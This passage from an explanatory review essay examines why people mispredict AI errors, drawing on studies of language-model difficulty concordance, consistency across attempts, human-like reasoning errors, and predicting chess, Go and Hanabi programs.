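The stronger model does better than the weaker one at 50 percent but worse at 99 percent, where it loses by about as much as GPT-4 lost to Alpaca. It loses because it gets more first answers right, which makes people slightly more confident about every second question, including those it will miss. This would happen whether its errors fell on questions people find easy or hard. People in this example underestimate the stronger model, giving it a 62.8 percent chance of being right when it is right 80 percent of the time. They give the weaker model 60.4 percent when it is right 40 percent of the time.

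The problem would remain even if people knew each model's success rate exactly. Suppose an observer can't tell which questions a model will miss, but correctly gives one model a 40 percent chance of success on every question and another a 95 percent chance. Over 100 questions, the weaker model makes 60 errors, none of them very surprising. The stronger model makes only five, but each is surprising because the observer expected a correct answer. If she always guesses the likelier result, she is wrong 40 times about the weaker model and five times about the stronger one. A measure based mainly on errors will therefore make a stronger model seem less predictable even as people predict it better.

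How surprising those errors are also depends on the competence profile. If the five errors fell on the questions that people find hardest, an observer who knew this would have doubted the model on exactly those questions. Detecting such a difference requires comparing people's beliefs about the questions a model misses with their beliefs about the questions it gets right. An AUC for each model would make this comparison, but Vafa and colleagues don't report one.

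So the reversal doesn't favor the dissimilarity explanation, although Vafa and colleagues present it as a result of misalignment between models and human expectations. It is also poor evidence that capability makes models harder to predict, since the reversal could occur even if people's beliefs fit the stronger model better overall.

Vafa and colleagues give real examples of errors that misled people. After seeing Llama-2 (70B) solve a problem about consumption and saving, people raised their expectations that it would solve a basic arithmetic problem, which it got wrong. But the researchers picked these examples because people had guessed wrong, so we can't tell from them how common such errors are.

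Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with newer models. A repeat would probably need harder questions, because the best current models would miss too few of the original questions to give a reliable score at the 99 percent threshold.

### Are people better at predicting people?

He and colleagues and MIT's article both cite the same research, by Vafa and colleagues, as showing that people predict other people well from one answer and predict language models poorly. But the main survey was only about language models. The comparison with people comes from a small experiment in an appendix, and Vafa and colleagues describe its results more cautiously.

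For that experiment, 15 people gave a total of 300 answers to questions from two tasks, high school chemistry and logic puzzles about the order of three objects. Other participants then saw one answer and estimated the chance that whoever gave it would get another question right. These participants knew that some answers came from people and some from AI, but not which. The analysis covered 585 pairs of questions.

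When participants were confident about whether the next answer would be right or wrong, their predictions were correct more often for human test-takers than for language models. This was true both when they expected a right answer and when they expected a wrong one. A simple difference in capability can't explain both results. If the language models had been consistently better than the test-takers, they would have been right more often in both cases, and if they had been consistently worse, less often in both.

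This fits the dissimilarity explanation better than the eight-model table does. As in the landing game when the pilot was hidden, participants couldn't have treated people and models differently because of preconceptions about machines. But the gap could also arise if the 15 people differed more in ability than the language models did, because one answer would then reveal more about a person than about a model, even if both found the same questions hard. The claim that people predict people better than they predict models is plausible, but an experiment with so few test-takers and only two tasks doesn't establish it well.

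An earlier study, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), shows that the label "AI" can itself change how people generalize. In the study, 203 people answered trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics, and after each set of 12 they estimated how many another person or an AI had gotten right. The researchers used different language models for different topics so that the AI's accuracy on each would be close to the person's.

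Participants who received no feedback expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 questions out of 12 and another person to beat them by 0.8. Two-thirds of the participants learned the true score after each set, but they still expected the AI's abilities in the four topics to be much more strongly correlated than a person's. The actual correlations were similar for both.

Neither explanation, in its simple form, accounts for this difference. The AI was about as capable as the person and had about the same strengths and weaknesses across topics. People treated it as having one general ability because they thought AIs were like that. This is the reverse of human projection, since here they would have predicted the AI better by judging it as they judged a person.

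### Defining a concept and using it

Two of the three researchers behind the survey later studied one way a first answer can mislead. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) observe that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions can expose the mistake. They call a minimal set of questions that a person can get right only by understanding the concept a keystone. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers the keystone correctly but gets the concept wrong elsewhere.

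"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. It used definitions as keystones, questions that people are assumed to answer correctly only if they understand the concept. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. After a correct definition, they failed 40 percent of the tasks in both writing and editing examples, and misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples they were given. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognized that they didn't.

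Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give the tasks to people, so their results don't show whether people who can define a concept can also do the tasks. If they can, a correct definition is good evidence that a person can use the concept but poor evidence that a model can. The paper does show examples of failures that its authors think no human who understood the concept would make. This is convincing for the rhymes but less so for game theory, where a student may well be able to define an equilibrium but not construct a game that has one. Some of the 40 percent may come from tasks that people also find hard.

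The researchers also asked models to write an example of a concept and then, in a separate request, judge whether the example fit the concept. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is no better than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64. Two models that reason at length, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, scored 0.03 and 0.04. So some fairly capable models were consistent with themselves, although DeepSeek-R1 still failed about half the editing tasks. All these models date from early 2025 or before.

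Researchers can make the same mistake as other users. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), which examines using language models in place of human participants, warns that human-like answers in one scenario can lead researchers to expect human-like answers in related ones.

### Learning the rule behind the answers

People can learn even a very strange pattern of failure if they discover the rule. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a battle game in which researchers planted failures in the AI. One version stopped attacking whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. No human would fail that way, but a participant who understood the rule could lure the enemies elsewhere.

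Finding the rule seems harder than applying it. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski et al., 2026) found that participants whose idea of an algorithm's goal fully matched the real one predicted its behavior with 97.5 percent accuracy. But in all but one version of the experiment, most participants had a different idea of the goal.

Asking a language model to explain its answer may not help people predict its other answers much. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without and then with its explanation of the original answer. Their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, while their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. They did worst when the follow-up reversed an assumption in the original question, with 36 percent accuracy without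 the explanation and 40 percent with it.

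## Thirty-two language models of growing size

People who don't know any rule behind a model's answers can still judge how hard a question looks. How much that helps them predict the model's errors depends on the model's difficulty concordance. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues measured difficulty concordance in 32 language models in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024). They wanted to see whether it improved as developers built larger models and trained them to follow instructions.

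The models date from 2020 to 2023 and belong to three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA, and BLOOM, from the open research project BigScience. The smallest had 350 million parameters and the largest of known size had 176 billion. Some were raw models, which had only learned to continue text. The others had further training, often with human feedback, to follow instructions.

### Five task sets and one scale of difficulty

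| Task set | What the model had to do | Items | Basis for difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two numbers of 1 to 100 digits | 3,142 | Number of carries |
| Anagrams | Unscramble a word of 3 to 20 letters | 1,570 | Number of letters |
| Geography | Name the largest city within a given distance of another city | 2,341 | How little known the given city is |
| Science | Answer multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | 1,544 | Human ratings |
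| Transformations | Rework given information, such as putting a patient's drugs in alphabetical order | 730 | Length of the text and how much of it must change |

The number of carries in an addition can't be compared directly with the number of letters in an anagram, so Zhou and colleagues asked people to attempt some of the items and say how hard they seemed. They used the results to fit a curve for each task set that converts its measure into a score from 0 to 100, which is the percentage of people that participants would expect to fail the item. Unscrambling "efe" scores 18, adding 24,427 and 7,120 scores 35, and solving a 16-letter anagram scores 97.

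The scale records what people expect, which suits a study of misprediction, but the easiest questions in a task set may not be easy in absolute terms. The easiest of the paper's three geography examples, naming the largest city within 27 kilometers of Toronto, scores 92 for difficulty. Few people would be surprised if a model failed such a question.

Each model received every item in 15 phrasings, for a total of about 4.2 million answers. Zhou and colleagues sorted the answers into correct, wrong and avoided. Avoided answers include refusals, excuses and text that doesn't answer the question.

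### No difficulty level without errors

Difficulty for humans predicted the models' success well. The share of correct answers fell clearly as difficulty rose on almost every task set, except for BLOOM on addition. But the models also failed at the easiest items. No LLaMA model got 60 percent right on any task set, even at the lowest difficulty level. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on items of medium and high difficulty and hardly at all on easy ones. It was nearly error-free only on science items up to medium difficulty.

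An example with invented numbers shows how both halves of this result can be true. Two models attempt 100 tasks at each of five levels of difficulty:

| Tasks passed out of 100 | Level 1 (easiest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Model Q | 90 | 75 | 60 | 45 | 30 |

Both models pass 60 percent of the tasks. Model Q's success rate falls with each of the five levels of difficulty, so its rank correlation with difficulty is −1, the strongest possible. Yet an observer who expects passes on the three easiest levels and failures on the other two correctly predicts all of model P's results and only 70 percent of model Q's. Ranking the tasks by difficulty gives an AUC of 1 for P and 0.75 for Q.

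Model Q resembles the real models. Zhou and colleagues calculated their correlations in the same way, by sorting items into 30 groups of similar difficulty and comparing the groups' success rates, so a strong correlation is weak evidence about single items. Their concordance score is stricter, because a model gets a high score only if its success rate drops steeply, as model P's does.

By that score, the instruction-trained models were less concordant than the raw ones, although they got more answers right. Capability rose a great deal across the models, but concordance stayed roughly level with size, and the most powerful instruction-trained models were no more concordant than the rest of their group. Part of the decline with instruction training may be an artifact, since a raw model that passes only a few of the easiest tasks also has a steep drop in success as tasks get harder.

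Zhou and colleagues suspect the cause is how developers train models. Larger collections of training text tend to include more difficult examples, and human feedback has usually penalized answers that hedge. They propose rewarding concordance directly during training.

### Wrong answers that look right

Raw models often produced text that nobody would take for an answer. Instruction training largely replaced such text with plausible wrong answers, and GPT-4 avoided almost no questions. In most cases, models avoided hard questions no more often than easy ones. A user can see at once that a refusal is a failure but has to check a plausible answer.

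In Zhou and colleagues' second human study, participants saw questions with models' answers and marked each answer as correct, wrong or avoided, or said they were unsure. They typically marked wrong answers as correct 10 to 40 percent of the time, according to Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots*. They rarely made this mistake on easy sums and on many of the anagrams, where answers are easy to check. Participants could tell which questions were hard, but they didn't reject more of the answers to those questions, even though models made more errors on them.

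Most participants were not experts, and a chemist would presumably catch more errors in chemistry. The study also measured how well people check an answer, which is a different skill from predicting it. Still, it suggests that people make little use of how hard a question is, even when doing so would help them.

### When a weak model is easier to predict

Early language models failed at sums as simple as 20 + 183. Zhou and colleagues point out that this made them highly predictable, and nobody used them for arithmetic. Later models could add numbers of 50 digits or more, so people began to rely on them, but then got a wrong answer to "Add 3913 and 92". The same model might get the sum right if the user typed "3913 + 92 =".

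Much of this follows from the base rate of correct answers. An observer who always guesses the more common result is right 98 percent of the time when a model gets either 2 or 98 percent of sums right, but only half the time when it gets 50 percent right. So as a model improves, predictions first get worse and then better, even if it keeps making the same kinds of errors.

The half-competent model is the hardest to predict here, so capability does affect predictability, but not in the way the capability explanation claims. The effect also depends on dissimilarity. If the model failed only on sums above a certain length, an observer who learned that length could predict every result, whatever the success rate.

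Mispredictions become more harmful for a different reason, which is that people stop checking a model's sums once it gets most of them right. Each remaining error can then do harm, whereas a model's failure at sums does no harm if nobody gives it any.

### The conflict with the school mathematics result

In the school mathematics experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, ChatGPT 3.5's errors were unrelated to human difficulty. The range of tasks probably accounts for most of the difference from the results here. School problems run from fourth grade to high school, while the science questions here run from basic facts to graduate-level chemistry, and the sums from 1 digit to 100 digits. A real relationship is hard to see over a narrow range. Restricting model Q's tasks to levels 1 and 2 would lower the AUC from 0.75 to 0.63.

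The measures of difficulty differ too. Dreyfuss and Raux counted how many people failed each problem, whereas Zhou and colleagues mostly used features such as the number of carries or letters. These features may make a task harder for almost any solver, since each additional carry is another chance for error. Dreyfuss and Raux also had only one answer per problem, while Zhou and colleagues averaged over 15 phrasings, which removes much of the noise. The choice of model probably matters less, because the 32 models include GPT-3.5-turbo, a close relative of the ChatGPT version in the mathematics experiment.

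### Easy tasks since 2024

None of the 32 models used tools or reasoned at length before answering, and Zhou and colleagues warn that models that do may behave differently. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) tested such models on fifteen older benchmarks that many developers considered solved. The researchers inspected every question that at least one model got wrong, corrected faulty answer keys and removed ambiguous questions. On most of the benchmarks, more than half of the apparent failures were due to mistakes in the benchmark.

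On most of the corrected benchmarks, every model from January 2025 still made mistakes, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length. In one question, someone stirs coffee with a pen, which is a bad idea because "it got full of ink", and the model must say whether "it" is the pen or the coffee. Most models, including the reasoning model o3-mini, got this wrong.

Vendrow and colleagues also found regular errors. When asked which of two events came second, several models named the first more than 85 percent of the time. An observer who knows the rule can easily predict this error, as with the car wash error.

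*Humanity's First Exam* shows that easy errors had become much rarer by late 2026. The finding that models improve without making fewer errors on easy items was true of GPT-4, but it no longer describes the strongest models, at least on text.

### The same request twice

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, studied how much results vary between attempts in AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps, such as searching the web or changing a customer's booking. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks five times. For each task, with p as the share of attempts that succeed, they calculated:

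consistency = (2p − 1)²

A model that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. One that succeeds in four of five attempts scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three of five scores 0.04.

Consistency was low for all the models. A combined reliability score, which also covers rewordings, technical faults and the model's stated confidence, improved only slightly over two years while accuracy rose quickly. The score improved moderately in customer service and hardly at all on the general tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways of solving a task, so their attempts vary more.

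Some of the lag may also come from tasks that models have started to solve but don't yet solve every time. Under the formula, a model that always fails a task has perfect consistency, while a better model that passes it four times in five has a consistency of 0.36. This unpredictability is irreducible for an observer, who would be wrong about one attempt in five even if she knew the model's success rate exactly.

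*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) also points to tasks at the edge of a model's ability. It measures the share of a model's error that comes from variation rather than from a consistent mistake. Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, that share fell with size on easy questions. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though the paper describes the rise as noisy.

Models have become steadier when users reword short requests. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 541 instructions, such as writing a blog post of at least 400 words, and on nine variants of each. Some variants only changed the phrasing, while others added a compatible request or altered a detail, such as the number of words. GPT-5 followed 95.9 percent of the original instructions, but it followed all ten versions of an instruction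 78.4 percent of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model, scored 61.6 and 27.9 percent. Requiring success on all ten versions therefore lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's score by more than half and GPT-5's by less than a fifth.

GPT-5's drop is less serious than it looks, because few systems pass ten tests in a row without a mistake. If GPT-5 failed each version independently 4.1 percent of the time, as it did the originals, it would pass all ten in only 66 percent of cases. It did better, so its failures must cluster on certain instructions. A user who learns which ones can avoid many of the errors.

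Users could also ask a model how sure it is. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models' stated confidence matches their success rates better than earlier models' did. On the general tasks, however, the models became no better at giving higher confidence to successful attempts than to failed ones. A user can therefore learn from a model's stated confidence roughly how often it succeeds, but not necessarily which answers to check.

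### Do better models err more like people?

The evidence doesn't show that models' errors become less human-like whenever their capability rises. If they did, the two explanations would lead to the same forecast, and every stronger generation would be harder to predict. Up to roughly human accuracy, better language models often err more like people. Beyond that, the resemblance seems to level off or decline, much as it did for image-recognition networks, though on many tests the best models make too few errors to tell.

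People and models share some errors in reasoning. In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) asked both to judge whether arguments were logically valid. Both tended to accept an invalid argument if its conclusion was believable, such as that some students write essays. They also tended to fail on the same items, even among arguments of the same type. But on a harder puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule, the large models did better than most people and made different mistakes.

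In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) later compared people with reasoning models on abstract puzzles. The solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The researchers tried to reconstruct the faulty rule behind each wrong answer. They had a language model make small edits to a program for the correct rule, and kept an edited program only if it produced exactly that wrong answer. This worked for about half of people's wrong answers and about half of the models'.

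People and models both often used a rule that was too simple or fitted only some of the examples. In one puzzle, the correct rule was to pick the least common object, and the faulty rule was to pick the rightmost object, which worked for the first two examples but not the third. How strongly models showed these tendencies depended on how much reasoning they did. An observer who knows the tendencies can guess what a wrong answer might look like, but not which puzzles a model will fail, since people and models can make the same kind of mistake on different puzzles.

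*Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct evidence that errors become more human-like. It uses a psychological theory that predicts when people will draw a false conclusion. In one example, people are told that either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. They are then told that Sally has a king. Most people conclude that Mary has an ace, which doesn't follow. According to the theory, they drop the second possibility because the new information seems to match the first.

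Richardson and colleagues generated 383 problems of this kind and gave them to 38 models. The higher a model ranked in general capability, the larger the share of its errors that matched the predicted human fallacy, though the correlation was modest (0.36). General capability was unrelated to how many of these problems a model got right, so differences in accuracy are unlikely to have produced this trend, though they may have produced the one in the image studies. But the study compared the models' errors with a theory's predictions, not with people's answers to the same problems, and it used only problems where the theory predicts a fallacy.

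Two studies of language also found that stronger models matched people more closely. In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025), a 32-billion-parameter model with reasoning switched on came closest among the open models to people's ranking of difficult sentence structures. In the word puzzles of *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), the commercial models found more words and agreed better with people about which puzzles were hard. But the models agreed with each other more than any of them agreed with people. Over 80 percent of people also found some words, including ones with doubled consonants, that the models missed more than 92 percent of the time.

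Other results suggest that models' resemblance to people peaks before their capability does. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compares 142 people with 46 models on everyday reasoning about causes. People got 71 percent right. A mid-sized model, Gemma 4 12B, best matched people's pattern of results and got 61 percent right. A larger model from the same family was about as accurate as people but matched their pattern less well.

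Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better Than Humans*, studied confusing statements about who did what to whom. People often misread verbs such as "kiss" and "hug" because they assumed the other person had kissed or hugged back. The two weakest models had trouble with the same verbs. GPT-5 and o1-mini were more accurate than people, who got 85 percent right when they could reread the statement and 73 percent when they couldn't. An earlier study had reported human accuracy of 90 percent, partly because it counted trivial control questions. When researchers overestimate how well people do, models can seem less human-like than they are.

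The strongest models are the hardest to place on this curve. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026), which compares models with children, could not relate human difficulty to the mathematics results of GPT-5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, because both got every question right. On the Dutch word puzzles of *The Shared Word* (2026), models generally did better on items that more people solved. But GPT-5.6 Sol also solved 72.5 percent of the 43 items on which all three human judgments were wrong. Anyone who expected it to fail where people fail would have been wrong about most of these items. The researchers inspected them by hand but found no single reason for its success.

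## Chess, Go and other games: predicting a stronger player

Puzzles that people can't solve but the model can, like the ones GPT-5.6 Sol solved, are still fairly rare in tests of language models. They are common in chess and Go, because the best programs have been stronger than any human for years. Observers can also see every legal move and judge a program's strength from its results against known opponents. Board games are therefore a good place to check whether people mispredict AI because it is more capable than they are.

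### The argument from Deep Blue

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, telling him "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge came to think that writers face this problem whenever they imagine an intelligence greater than their own.

*Vingean uncertainty*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies the idea to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's exact moves could play as well as it did by making them. Its programmers couldn't play that well, so they couldn't have foreseen all its moves. But they knew it would try to win, and they could expect it to beat most opponents. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described this in 2008 as a "weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and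 the predictability of outcomes".

The essay illustrates the difference with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. On each turn, an observer assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. If she gives each of 20 legal moves a 5 percent chance, she is equally unsure what either program will do next, but she expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. When Deep Blue makes a move she thought unlikely, she concludes that it probably saw something she missed, whereas she would conclude that the same move by RandomBlue was probably a blunder.

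Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turned the argument into a short proof. He defines a superintelligence as a system smarter than any person. If a person could accurately predict its decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the system, which contradicts the definition. Yampolskiy adds a rule of thumb that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the system. The capability explanation depends on something like this rule, but the rule doesn't follow from the proof.

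### What the argument assumes

The proof rules out only perfect prediction. Suppose an observer foresees 95 percent of an engine's moves, and a game lasts 40 moves. She will be wrong about two moves per game on average, and if her errors are independent, she will predict a whole game correctly only 13 percent of the time. Two inferior moves can easily lose a game of chess, so she could foresee nearly all of the engine's moves and still lose almost every game to it. Yampolskiy accepts that people can predict better than chance, but experiments are needed to measure how much better.

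The argument also depends on the observer predicting by thinking about the game. A reader commenting on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* objects that someone could work through all of Deep Blue's calculations on paper. That person would know the next move but would also be playing as well as Deep Blue, so this doesn't refute the argument. The objection matters more in practice, because an observer with a copy of a system can often run it in advance instead of guessing.

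Being able to predict an action must also be enough to perform it. This holds in chess, where anyone can move a bishop, but not in basketball, where a fan can foresee a star's shot without being able to make it. The game must also be complicated enough for one player to outplay another. In noughts and crosses, an observer can already know the best moves, and no program can improve on them.

Even when these assumptions hold, the argument doesn't cover systems weaker than the observer. Yampolskiy quotes an Arbital article's concession that an AI could be less competent than a human and still be unpredictable, because it searches among options that people have trouble handling. People would mispredict such an AI solely because its cognition differs from theirs.

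The argument also doesn't apply to predictions about whether a system will succeed at a task. Solving a problem is an outcome, like winning a game, and the argument implies that people should become more confident about outcomes as a system gets stronger. So it can't explain why people misjudged which school mathematics problems ChatGPT would solve.

Outcomes can also be surprising. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes programs trained to exploit weaknesses in KataGo, a superhuman Go program. They beat KataGo despite playing Go badly. One of the researchers, a novice, defeated two of these programs, and one that played more than 2,300 games on a public server ranked at about the level of a novice. A prediction based on both sides' usual strength would have wrongly favored KataGo. The expectation that a stronger player will win is based on its record against ordinary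 opponents, and it can fail against an opponent unlike any of them.

### How often an engine makes the human move

A chess player who relies on human projection would predict that an engine makes the move she would make herself. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) gives an idea of how well that would work by comparing the moves people made in online games with the moves engines chose in the same positions. Strong versions of Leela, an open-source engine modeled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, agreed with people at most 46 percent of the time. No version of Stockfish, a more traditional engine, agreed as often. Agreement of 46 percent is far better than chance, since positions often have 30 or so legal moves.

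One version of Leela chose the same move as the human 40 percent of the time whether the human was rated 1100, 1500 or 1900, even though a 1900 player scores about 99 percent against an 1100 player under the standard rating formula. If surprise were proportional to the gap in strength, better players should agree with the engine more often. However, the agreement includes human mistakes that the engine happened to share, and the players were choosing their own moves rather than guessing Leela's. Stronger players may know more about how engines play and use that knowledge when they guess.

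Some evidence also suggests that strength contributes to surprise. *Predicting User Perception of Move Brilliance in Chess* (2024) uses a statistical model to predict which moves users of the chess site Lichess will call brilliant. The model predicts that a move will seem less brilliant if both a weak and a strong engine rate it highly. People apparently admire moves whose value a weak player would miss, which is the kind of surprise Vinge's argument is about. But a user can call a move brilliant without having tried to predict it.

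### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's moves

In the second game of its match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's AlphaGo surprised both him and the commentators with move 37. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for similar ideas in AlphaZero's chess and tried to teach them to people. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games.

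Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones it had considered, and looked for a pattern in the network's internal activity that was stronger along the preferred line. In their notation, z⁺ is the activity at a step of the preferred line, z⁻ is the activity at the same step of a worse line, and v is a list of weights that represents the idea:

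make v as sparse as possible, subject to v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

They kept an idea only if an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn it from example positions and apply it to new ones. This test and the accompanying selection removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. They also dropped ideas that could be explained as well by patterns in human games as by patterns in AlphaZero's games.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first looked for the best move in a set of positions. They then studied the same positions with AlphaZero's moves and continuations, and finally tried new positions based on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

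| Grandmaster | Matches before study | Matches after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one position, a grandmaster chose the natural move, bringing a bishop to a good square near the center. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further to provoke a black pawn advance, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. That advance weakened the black king's defenses enough for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later.

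The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 ideas, did no better on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 positions per idea, with a standard error of 0.12. If each idea is one observation, the counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3, but the gain would still be statistically significant. There was no control group, so some of the gain may have come from easier positions in the second test, or from a general lesson that the obvious move was probably wrong. The researchers also selected positions where AlphaZero's ideas were unlike human ones, so the initial 25 percent is weak evidence about ordinary games.

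AlphaZero's strength and style stayed the same throughout, and only the grandmasters' knowledge changed. After studying a dozen or so positions, they matched almost twice as many of its moves, though they can't have closed much of the gap in overall strength. This suggests people can learn to predict more of a program's moves even when it is much stronger than they are.

However, this result doesn't favor dissimilarity over capability. AlphaZero's unfamiliar moves were also better, so a grandmaster who learned to find them became stronger in those positions. Learning its style therefore also meant catching up with its strength, as Vinge's argument implies.

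Other research suggests that AlphaZero's thinking is only partly alien. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that many human chess concepts emerged in the network during training. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the center with up to 85 percent accuracy, but the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength, encoded them with only 50 to 65 percent accuracy. In that network at least, the processing that contributes more to playing strength also seems to be less human.

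### Strong engines with weak partners

Chess players often copy an engine's recommended move and then find that they can't follow it up. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) tried to build engines whose moves a weaker partner could follow up. The partner was a version of Maia, an engine that imitates human players. This version was trained on games by players rated about 1100, around the 20th percentile on Lichess.

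In one of their team games, a coin toss before each move decides whether the strong or the weak partner makes it. In the other, called hand and brain, the strong partner names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak partner chooses a move with it. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that, when he names the piece, he often picks a worse option that suits his partner better.

Hamade and colleagues built three kinds of engine for these games. One searched through future positions using Maia's judgments, another looked two turns ahead, taking Maia's moves into account, and the third was a copy of Leela with further training in team play. All three beat Leela when each side had Maia as its weak partner. Counting a draw as half a win, the engine that looked two turns ahead scored 66.5 percent in the coin-toss game but 14 percent against Leela in ordinary chess. The engine that searched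 with Maia's judgments did best in hand and brain, scoring about 60 percent, but it scored 0.5 percent against Leela in ordinary chess.

These engines differed from Leela in both strength and style. Maia did badly when Hamade and colleagues put it in the strong partner's role, so being weaker than Leela wasn't enough to make a good partner. In another test, they replaced the weak partner with a limited version of Stockfish that plays about as well as Maia but very differently. The engines trained to play with Maia now lost to Leela. Since the two weak partners were similar in strength, the difference in style must have caused the change.

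This is good evidence that strength alone doesn't determine whether a weaker player can work with a stronger one, but it is only indirect evidence about prediction, because none of the partners were people and a partner can follow up a move well without having foreseen it. The engines also won partly by setting traps for the weak player on the other team. The retrained copy of Leela had no measurable immediate benefit on its own partner's moves, so its success may have little to do with being easy to understand.

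### A card game with unfamiliar partners

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. They give each other a limited number of hints about color or number, and score up to 25 points by playing cards in the right order. A player has to work out why a partner gave a hint, so misreading the partner lowers the score.

In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues had 29 people play three games of Hanabi with each of two programs, without telling them which was which. SmartBot follows rules that people wrote. Other-Play was trained by reinforcement learning and designed to cooperate with partners it had never met. In earlier research, SmartBot had scored about 23 points and Other-Play about 24 when each played with copies of itself.

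People's teams scored about equally well with either program, but the players clearly preferred SmartBot. According to MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, the players found Other-Play unpredictable and unreliable, and disliked it even when the team did well. As in the landing game with equal success rates, the programs differed in style but were roughly equal in strength. Unlike the students in that game, these players were never asked to predict what their partner would do, so the study measured how predictable the programs felt. With only 29 people, it could also have missed a moderate difference in scores.

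The programs were equally good only with human partners. In *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) later paired many Hanabi programs with each other. With unrelated partners, a version of Other-Play averaged 16.4 points and SmartBot averaged 10.4. Most of those partners had, like Other-Play, learned by reinforcement learning, which may have made Other-Play easier for them to work with. A program's strength in a cooperative game depends on its partner, so researchers can't fully separate strength from similarity to the partner.

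The later study also had 241 people play with eight of the programs, which differed widely in strength and style. The team's score only weakly predicted which partners people liked. Siu and colleagues found better predictors, including how varied a program's actions were and how often it made moves that were clearly good or bad whatever its partner did, such as discarding a card it knew it could play. They advise developers to avoid moves that look irrational to people. These preferences don't show which programs people could predict, however.

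### Guessing an agent's next target

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, asked 124 people who had not studied AI to predict what a trained program would do in a simple strategy game they had built. The program controls a tank and must attack something in one of four areas of a map. It gains points for damaging enemies and loses points for damaging friends or taking damage itself. Participants predicted its target in 14 situations and saw what it did after each prediction.

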